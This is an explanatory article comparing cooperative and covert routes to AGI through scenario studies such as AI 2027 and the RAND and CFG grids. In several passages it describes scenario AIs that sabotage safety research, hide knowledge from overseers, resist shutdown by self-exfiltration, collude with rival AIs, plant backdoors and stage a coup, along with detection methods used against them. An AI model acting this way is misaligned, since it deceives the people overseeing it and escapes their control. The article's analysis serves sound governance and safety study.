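# Cooperative and covert routes to advanced AI, and how scenario planning compares them

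## What the two routes are and how scenarios compare them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and both governments increasingly treat it as a matter of national security. Rivals could take a cooperative route, in which they share safety rules, can check that the others follow them, and often share safety research. Or a company or state could take a covert route, working in secret in the hope of building AGI first. Since 2025, several groups have written scenarios, built game models and run role-play exercises that compare the two routes. Neither route has been completed, so the comparison depends heavily on how people construct imaginary cases.

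### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the policy institute RAND, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* requires only that AI could match or exceed people across most cognitive domains. A system might meet the second definition years before the first, so two scenarios with different dates for AGI may disagree only about what the term means.

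Superintelligence is a higher level of capability. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that argues against racing, defines it as AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. A scale in the British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) helps to place both terms. At the lowest level, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the middle, it matches most humans at most tasks, and at the top, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

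Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. As AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains, AI chips carry out many calculations in parallel, which suits this work far better than an ordinary processor does. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after a widely used Nvidia chip. The research group Epoch AI gives the rule in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026):

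H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For scale, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. H100e measures only theoretical peak speed, so two fleets with the same count can differ in memory, networking and how much useful work their owners get out of them.

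Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to a scenario about a US–China agreement, treats the theft of weights as largely preventable with guarded data centres. It warns that algorithmic progress, meaning methods that yield the same capability from less compute, can still leak because researchers can often memorise it.

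### Three kinds of secrecy

People say "secret AI project" of three situations that have little in common beyond the secrecy.

A company can hide work from the public through internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. They expect companies to do more of this, because a model that can do AI research helps to build its successor, and a leader that keeps such a model in-house can pull further ahead. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and one participant described a middle course in which a company never releases its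 strongest model but sells cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

Secrecy of this sort is mostly legal. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither the law nor the code specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose or make public. A regulator may therefore know about a model that the public does not know about.

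A state can try to hide a national AI project from its rivals. The project's existence would be hard to conceal, but its methods, progress and weights might stay secret. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that a project built with today's supply chain could end up with Chinese hardware in its data centres that enables surveillance or sabotage.

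Lastly, a party to an agreement can hide a breach from its partners. Below, "covert project" means only this. It presupposes a treaty, inspectors and a register of declared compute, which lists the chips and data centres that each party has reported and opened to checks. The cheating party has to find chips that are missing from the register. In the agreement that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes, those might be 1.5 per cent of a country's chips. Estimating how far and how soon a project could get with so few chips is very different from estimating what a superpower could do with its whole industrial effort.

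Evidence about one of these situations transfers poorly to the others. AI companies keep models to themselves today, but no treaty obliges them to disclose anything, so their secrecy is little evidence of whether China or the United States would cheat on a treaty. Remedies can also work against each other. If every laboratory had to publish its research, companies could hide much less from the public, but a covert project could use the published methods without having to develop them. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* accepts this trade-off because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

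### Three kinds of cooperation

"Cooperation" can also mean several things. In its most demanding form, rivals pool their work in one shared project. *The Manhattan Trap* notes proposals for a single international effort to build superintelligence. Partners in such a project would have little to hide from one another about the technology, but they would have to agree on who controls the project and who may use what it builds.

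Rivals can instead keep separate projects under common rules that each side inspects. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview about the same US–China plan, describe an arrangement in which each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing, without a single global regulator. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why this might hold. If breaking the rules leaves developers worse off than keeping them, cautious developers gain an advantage over reckless ones. This depends on detection as well as punishment. Suppose a developer gains *c* by cheating, inspectors catch a breach with probability *p*, and the penalty is *L*. Cheating leaves the developer worse off on average only when *pL* is greater than *c*. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed ten times the gain, and for AGI that gain includes whatever a developer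 expects from arriving first.

The remaining option is a joint halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. Present-day AI would stay in use. A halt gives up more than common rules do, but in one respect it requires less intrusive inspection. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* observes that countries could enforce a ban on large-scale AI research through compute declarations and physical visits, without giving each other digital access to the machines. Common rules, by contrast, require inspectors to see what the chips are doing. Neither kind of inspection would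 catch new ideas that researchers work out on paper.

Published comparisons do not always keep these apart. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses a single yes-or-no entry for a multilateral safety agreement, which covers both a ban on AI above some threshold and a rule that confines such AI to designated international companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, compares a global halt, a US national project, lightly regulated private development and a standoff under mutual threats of sabotage. Only the halt depends on rivals agreeing to cooperate, so readers cannot use the comparison to judge how a halt would fare against common rules. A national project also does not rule out later cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) motivates its work on inspection partly with a story in which the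 US and China have each merged their AI companies into a national programme.

Work on this subject predates the recent scenarios. In 2018 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, devoted its annual AGI strategy meeting to coordination between great powers. In the meeting's report, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended early cooperation on concrete, low-stakes issues to create precedent and infrastructure for harder ones. A second meeting followed in San Francisco on 20 June 2019. In its report, which has the same main title, Duettmann, Karp and colleagues found no existing mechanism through which Chinese and foreign developers could coordinate on reducing risk. They suggested exploring scenario planning as one of the next steps.

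### Why scenarios and not forecasts

The first argument for using scenarios is that predictions about AI have a poor record. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, collects the evidence. In a large survey, AI experts gave widely different answers, which also changed with the wording of the question. In a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI progress, the crowd on the prediction site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance, though other analysts have judged the site's AI record more favorably. Another tournament brought trained forecasters and subject experts together for months and rewarded them for persuading one another, but their estimates of extinction risk from AI still did not converge.

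Those results are several years old, and forecasters may have improved since. But even better forecasters would face a problem: they normally start from how often similar events have turned out one way or the other, and there are no past transitions to AGI to count. The Government Office for Science calls this deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It recommends testing policies against several plausible futures and looking for a policy that does tolerably well in most of them.

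### Five ways to build a comparison

The simplest tool is a grid. A planner picks two uncertainties, takes two extremes of each, and gets four futures. Convergence Analysis gives a slightly larger example that combines three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. A grid shows how factors interact, which a list of separate factors would not. For example, early AGI could be better than late AGI if safety turns out to be easy, even though late AGI may look preferable when timing is considered alone.

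The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. One study of European competition law chose five factors and arrived at 486 combinations. Another, with 14 factors, arrived at 15,116,544. Authors therefore prune the grid, and much of the judgement goes into deciding what to cut. For its original set, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations, cut them to 13 for coherence and had experts vote for five. CFG started with nine yes-or-no factors, which make 512 combinations, and removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It excluded any future with no multilateral agreement in which one developer leads all others by a year while the American lead over China is under a year. That future is possible on CFG's own definitions, because the leading developer could be Chinese. In the British set, the only future in which AI outperforms experts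 at nearly everything also has weak international cooperation, so planners cannot use the set to see how cooperation would affect a world of very fast progress.

A branching story follows one chain of events closely and splits it at a decision. *AI 2027*, a scenario about a secretive race, splits into two endings. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, describes it as a best guess informed by trends, wargames and expert feedback. Branching stories handle decision points well because the author has to say who chooses, when and with what information. However, they are bad at conveying confidence. The AI Futures Project concedes in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that it is awkward to write "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a narrative, and that readers cannot tell which details the outcome depends on.

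The same essay argues for writing a prescriptive scenario, a detailed story of what should happen. It argues that anyone with a policy for AGI should be able to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. Many proposals fail this test. "Beat China to AGI" leaves open what the winner does with a lead of perhaps a year. The signatories to an international agreement would otherwise be racing and will be looking for a way out. A liability law may have no effect on a company that is already running a risky system internally with a competitor two months behind.

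The essay also describes a contradiction the method exposed in the group's own work. The group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers, then noticed that much of the technology for verifying the pause did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story.

Passing this test is a low bar, as the essay acknowledges. It compares the test to requiring a blueprint from every firm that bids for a building contract, which eliminates bad bids but does not pick the winner. The test also assumes that actors follow their interests, and one reader commented on the essay that recent American policy has often failed to do so. The group's own prescriptive scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, handles this problem by stipulating that America makes only good choices while every other country behaves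 naturally, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The scenario can therefore test whether China would accept the deal, but not whether Washington would offer it.

In role-play exercises, the participants decide how the scenario unfolds, rather than a single author. They play governments, companies or AI systems and respond to one another's moves. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise because each player pursues the goals of the assigned role, so cooperation happens only if someone finds it worthwhile. Players can surprise the organisers, and a plan that looked stable on paper may fail within an afternoon. But the outcome depends on who takes part and how the umpire rules, so even twenty sessions with similar players can't be treated as a random sample of possible futures.

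Formal game models include the least detail of the five. The modeller lists the players, their options and what each gains from every combination of choices, then works out which choices neither side would want to change alone. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, builds a series of such games for the United States and China, and the prospects for cooperation change as he adds assumptions about weapons, repeated play and shared catastrophe. Game models are most useful for showing exactly which assumption changes the answer. Other evidence is needed to judge whether real leaders see the gains and losses as the modeller does.

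None of these tools produces a probability. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work, and CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive". Readers tend to assign probabilities anyway, and added detail tends to make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added event makes the whole story less likely. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has about an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. Psychologists call the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely the simulation heuristic, and the AI Futures Project admits that it can mislead a scenario's writer as well as its reader.

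The project addresses this by writing several scenarios from different starting points and preferring policies that work in many of them. Convergence Analysis suggests a division of labour that seems even sounder. If a strategy succeeds in some scenarios and fails in others, comparing them shows what separates the two groups, and forecasters can then work on that narrower question.

### Where development stands in late 2026

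American companies lead AI development. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. China leads in models whose weights anyone can download, according to the Government Office for Science. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

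## AI 2027: a secretive race with two endings

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows the covert route month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. They drafted one period at a time, asking what seemed most plausible next, and arrived at an ending in which AI kills almost everyone. They then returned to a decision late in the story and looked for the likeliest way humans could stay in control from there. The two endings are unequal as forecasts, because the authors chose the good outcome first and then looked for a path to it. They recommend neither ending, and made their own proposal later, in *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes that proposal as a verified US–China slowdown that would spread development over perhaps a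 decade.

### How the race goes behind closed doors

The leading developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. It builds AI mainly to speed up AI research, and the AI Futures Project measures the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Overall AI progress accelerates less, because about half of it normally comes from extra compute, which grows at its usual rate. With a multiplier of 10, overall progress is about five times faster.

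The secrecy begins in January 2027 with a model called Agent-2. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. The company cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, though it also wants the model for its own research. The people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team that built it, company leaders, security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain has defined deployment as external release, so the institute does not see Agent-2. In May, the company sidelines or fires staff who sympathise with AI safety concerns, fearing they might blow the whistle. In July, it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model to the public, but keeps its strongest systems for internal use.

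China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its government merges the best researchers into a collective led by the company DeepCent and sends most new chips to a single guarded site at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence steals Agent-2's weights. The attackers use an insider's credentials to enter about 25 servers, copy roughly 4 per cent of the model from each and finish in under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its site from outside networks. By August, DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. Chinese diplomats raise the idea of an arms control treaty, but the US government shows no interest.

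### The vote on Agent-4

In September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times faster. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but rewarded honesty only where graders could check it. Agent-4 is now working on a successor that will be loyal to it.

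The safety team has two pieces of evidence against Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been devoting some of its capacity to sabotaging the work. Detectors that read the model's internal activity also keep registering thoughts about deception and takeover. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and the detectors are prone to false alarms. The team wants to suspend Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. Company leaders are interested, but they fear that a pause would let China take the lead.

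In October, someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments discover that Washington has been showing them obsolete models. The White House responds with an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. Worried researchers tell the committee that everything depends on a system nobody can trust. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

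The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. The evidence and the leak are the same in both, so the outcome depends on how two members vote. Publicity forces the government to take part in the decision but does not determine the result. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the company leaders and defence officials who decide stand to lose a great deal of power by slowing down.

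After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then gains the trust of the committee, the government and the armed forces, largely by giving excellent advice and keeping alarming evidence from them.

In AI 2027, after the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, multiplying its expertise by five. The researchers take saved versions of the model from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, they contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has largely learned how to read the internal workings of AI systems and has been hiding this knowledge, and OpenBrain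 shuts it down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow, which makes it slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70 for Agent-4.

Secrecy matters most at this point in the plot. The people who catch Agent-4 were available all along, but OpenBrain had kept them out. Several other changes also help them succeed, including the loss of the shared memory and a new lie detector, so we can't tell from the story how much outside review would achieve alone. Kokotajlo has since conceded that Agent-4 accepts its shutdown too easily in this ending, and that a real system would probably resist.

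The project is not open in the slowdown ending either. The President uses emergency powers to shut down the projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. An enlarged committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials controls the AI. Its members can read one another's conversations with the models, which makes plotting harder, but some are already fantasising about taking over the world. The good ending depends on the committee using its power reasonably well.

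The authors have limited confidence in this scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, their role-play exercise begins in April 2027 of the story because later events do not feel close to a robust prediction. Players have taken the story in many directions from there. In some games, governments leave power to the leading company. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war.

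### The US–China deals

Both endings include a treaty, and in both the treaty conceals a bargain between AI systems.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | China offers major concessions for a pause, and the US President refuses | Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the governments agree on nothing |
| Public treaty | In 2029, both countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1 | In July 2028, both countries agree to move to new chips that can run only Consensus-1 |
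| Hidden bargain | The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, divide power between themselves | The American AI trades resources in space for the Chinese AI's cooperation |
| Who knows | Neither government | The White House, but not Beijing |
| Result | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 | A coup that the AIs have planned removes China's government around 2030 |

The refusal in the race ending rests on a simple question that OpenBrain's leaders put to the President: "Why stop when we are winning?" The failed talks in the slowdown ending are more informative, because both governments have reasons to want a deal and their engineers have ideas for enforcing one. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, which is easy to verify but very expensive. Or each side could help design tamper-resistant devices that report what the other's chips are doing. Both sides would assume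 some cheating, but *AI 2027* estimates that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the former compute could do research at only about 5 per cent of the former speed. The obstacle is political, since neither government wants to appear to give in and neither believes the devices can guarantee the other's honesty.

At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats correctly warn China that its AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. After years of secrecy and theft, Chinese leaders suspect a trick. They agree to run American-designed tests on their own machines, where DeepCent-2 may control the security, and the tests find nothing wrong.

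International monitors could confirm that a country has replaced its old chips, but that would not show what goals Consensus-1 has. Both treaties are therefore poor examples of the cooperative route. *AI 2027* never describes two governments that understand their own AI, check each other's work and keep an agreement, so the slowdown ending is mainly evidence about what one country could do alone.

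Even the bargain between the AIs may be harder to reach than *AI 2027* suggests. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, argues that a model's values are tied to its whole architecture, so it may be impractical to extract them and put them into a successor. Two rival AIs might then prefer to fight, or to gamble on which of them survives, because neither could be sure the new system would respect its share.

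### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Kokotajlo drew the policy lesson in an essay published the same month, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for some months, because its leaders will fear public backlash and competitors. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking the safety case, the argument that the system is safe enough to use. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which objections to take seriously. Experts elsewhere could not point out mistakes in the safety case because they would not have seen it.

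He also objects to the power this would give the group. Whoever directs an AI that outperforms everyone else's experts has an advantage over legislatures, courts and voters, who cannot restrain a project they do not know about. This objection holds even if the technical work goes perfectly, since in the slowdown ending the American AI is aligned but the world still depends on the intentions of a committee.

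Kokotajlo argues that secrecy, usually defended as a way to keep a dangerous rival from catching up, will fail against the rival that matters most. He expects the Chinese government to find out what is happening while the American public does not, much as Soviet intelligence learned of the Manhattan Project while it stayed hidden from Americans.

Kokotajlo once argued that when a company announces a milestone, its rivals learn that the goal is within reach, so they may invest more and take less care. He dropped this argument because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless of what the leader announced.

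That is more convincing for some rivals than for others. In *AI 2027*, China commits itself to an all-out effort in mid-2026 but is short of chips, so an announcement would hardly speed it up. A government or investor who had not yet decided to join the race might well respond to one. Secrecy also works better in the scenario than Kokotajlo's argument implies. American wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy in August 2027, and DeepCent has to train its own models from then on. But this secrecy protects weights and research methods, and a company could guard those while still telling the public what its AI can do and how it tested it. That would answer much of Kokotajlo's complaint.

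### More racers, and a slower or faster takeoff

By early 2026, several American companies were competing for the lead, whereas *AI 2027* had only one in front. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* reworks the story with three companies within a month of one another in AI progress. In this version, Agent-4 also fights back when it expects OpenBrain to shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with China's leading AI. After the shutdown, it spreads copies of itself online, and more than a dozen countries choose to run it.

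According to the variant, a closer race has three effects. First, each company finds it harder to slow down. Second, companies need revenue, so they release strong models earlier, and the public and government learn sooner what AI can do. In the story, one company's model causes four deaths in a hospital, and the resulting anger prepares Washington to act when the Agent-4 memo leaks. Third, there are more kinds of powerful AI, which raises both the chance that at least one is safe and the chance that at least one is dangerous. If three developers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of making their AI safe, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent.

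One developer does succeed in the variant, and its AI, Elara-3, negotiates with the two misaligned ones. Governments sign an arms control treaty that at first requires them to switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, because the chips built to enforce the treaty will take nearly a year to make. The AIs secretly agree that humanity and Elara-3 will keep a quarter of the resources in space. Kokotajlo finds this sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises.

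The better outcome is weak evidence that more competitors make the world safer. The author gave little weight to the added race pressure, reasoning that OpenBrain spends only 3 per cent of its compute on alignment even in the original. He also assumed that alignment was somewhat easier and the US government more competent. Early release is the effect most relevant to the covert route, but real events have so far only partly matched it. In November 2026, with several companies near the front, Mills still reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back far stronger models than they had released.

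The variant keeps the original dates because its author thinks the speed of takeoff (the passage from automated AI research to superintelligence) matters more than the year it begins. A similar story could start in 2030 or 2035. In *AI 2027*, AI takes about a year to go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating humans at everything, and the authors consider a pace five times slower or faster plausible.

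The more AI speeds up research, the more a given period of secrecy can hide. If AI makes algorithmic progress 3 times as fast, a company that conceals its work for three months conceals nine months of ordinary progress. At 50 times, it conceals more than twelve years of progress, unless research runs into limits first. A rival's two-month lag also matters more, so a fast takeoff makes leaders more afraid to pause and leaves diplomats less time to develop ways to verify a deal. If takeoff lasted five years, outsiders could catch up with much of a company's knowledge before the decisive choices came.

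### How the forecast has held up

The year in the title misled many readers. When the scenario appeared, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year for AGI, but the dates by which they thought it was 50% likely ranged from 2028 to 2035, as the AI Futures Project later made clearer. The scenario's detail gives people something to test, and in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed.

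Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual rate of change with the predicted rate for each quantitative prediction, and found that progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the results depend partly on judgement, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 per cent in February. An outside project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, publishes the evidence for and against each prediction, but it uses their grades as one of its reference points.

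Their forecasts have moved in both directions. In July 2025, their expected date for an AI that could replace the best human programmers became about a year and a half later. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for a similar milestone, the full automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and began to base them partly on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

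A larger revision followed in November. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80 per cent of the acceleration. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end Anthropic would probably be behind the scenario. The result also does not cancel the earlier grades, which covered many other measures.

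*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many sceptical reactions, but also a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

The events that matter most for comparing the two routes, including the theft of Agent-2, the leak and the committee's vote, all fall in 2027, so favorable assessments of the scenario so far mostly concern its technology predictions. All the forecasters behind the November update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in the scenario. They define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

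## RAND's eight futures and the Centre for Future Generations' five

*AI 2027* combines secrecy with a single leading company, so readers cannot separate the effects of the two. Two studies from 2025 use grids of scenarios instead of one story. Each varies the number of developers near the front of the field and describes what might follow.

### RAND's two questions

In the RAND paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight possible futures. They looked for futures with the largest consequences, including unlikely ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it. They tested early drafts in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They also list the assumptions behind each final scenario, a method RAND calls assumption-based planning. Planners who know these assumptions can watch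 for signs that a scenario is becoming more or less plausible.

The grid combines two questions. The first is whether several developers race closely or one actor leads. The second is who gains power as a result, which could be the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops.

| | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The US gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
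| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In Cold War 2, AGI remains so expensive that only large firms and states can build it. The United States and China each try to deny the other research and resources, but they end up with roughly equal systems. This counts as a gain for China because the US loses its clear economic and military advantage. Both countries deploy autonomous drones, submarines and cyber weapons, so a misjudgement over Taiwan could start a war. Their rivalry also makes it hard to coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest that more transparency and unofficial talks between experts could reduce the danger.

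The New '90s is named for the decade of American dominance that followed the Cold War. In this scenario, AI is better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides who gets access, instead of letting the technology spread. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it.

The scenario that ends in multilateral governance begins with companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all building AGI. The US and the EU agree on common rules, and the US works with its allies to keep advanced chips and data from China and Russia. This differs from the cooperative route defined earlier because the allies are cooperating against a rival. In their conclusion, Pavel and colleagues cite the scenario as evidence that governance depends on trust between major powers and on institutions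 that can monitor compliance, but the scenario includes no agreement with China to monitor.

Only The Corked Bottle has a treaty between the main rivals. A large AI malfunction, such as one that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into restricting AGI development and opening their data centres to international monitors. The United States and China both sign but secretly continue development. The treaty slows them down, but monitoring is patchy, and each watches the other for suspicious scientific breakthroughs or economic growth. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. They gave interviewees a simpler version, in which fear of the risks halted AGI, and did not mention cheating.

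The other four scenarios also have no agreement between rivals. In The Wild Frontier, cheap AGI spreads beyond any state's control, and in The AGI Coup, a few companies hastily build AI systems that take power. In Authoritarian Advantage, China uses AGI for surveillance and influence abroad while automation and disinformation weaken the United States. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that the American lead will become permanent and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan.

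Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is "perhaps the most crucial factor" in AGI development. Centralised development favours established powers with large resources, while decentralised development may empower more actors but also makes dangerous systems more likely to spread. Governments can influence the degree of centralisation through export controls, research funding and international rules.

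The grid alone cannot support that ranking. By design, it has a scenario in every cell, so every outcome appears in both columns, and knowing how centralised development is does not tell a planner who will gain. The interviews provide better evidence. Many experts said that a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern than one with many.

The choice of outcomes matters more for comparing the two routes. All four outcomes concern power. Pavel and colleagues include a fifth, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain on the rest of the world, in the first two rows because one side usually gains more. A treaty that left both sides equally strong and much safer would fit none of the rows, even though that result is the main promise of cooperation.

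### CFG's five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) arranged the scenarios built from its nine yes-or-no factors along two axes. The first runs from gradual to fast progress, depending on whether AI that automates research causes capabilities to grow rapidly. The second runs from centralised development, with one dominant actor, to decentralised development among many competitors. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) admit in *Advanced AI* that the axes are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. Each narrative in CFG's *The future of AI* splits into two endings.

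| Scenario | Progress | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | A bright winter: the boom ends, but useful AI spreads widely | Decentralised mayhem: hackers exploit freely available models |
| Big AI | Gradual | The agent economy: European and open models give users an alternative to the American giants | Silicon blackmail: American companies use Europe's dependence to resist regulation |
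| Diplomacy | Fast | Licensed utopia: a few companies build advanced AI under a treaty | Unstable pause: a limited US–China deal gives way to classified competition |
| Arms race | Fast | Hot war: China invades Taiwan and automated forces escalate the fighting | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff forces a truce |
| Take-off | Fast | The cognitive revolution: AI largely runs a prosperous world | Loss of control: misaligned AI systems take over |

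The Diplomacy scenario is the most useful for comparing the routes, because the same agreement can lead to either a cooperative or a competitive ending. In September 2027, the company FrontierAI releases Nova, a personal AI agent. Months earlier, Nova had hidden backdoors in the company's systems while helping engineers improve their security. After a user presses it for quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova uses a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers. The copies make about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft, before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut them down.

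The damage is small, but the public is frightened. Governments pool money for alignment research, and companies agree to share their alignment methods even where secrecy would give them an advantage. In February 2029, a cautious developer called EthosAI announces that it cannot safely release its newest model. Its filters catch 95 per cent of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but a single successful attempt might help terrorists build a biological weapon. The company asks Washington and Beijing to ban models above a certain capability, including those for internal use, because humans could lose control of a system while it is still in training.

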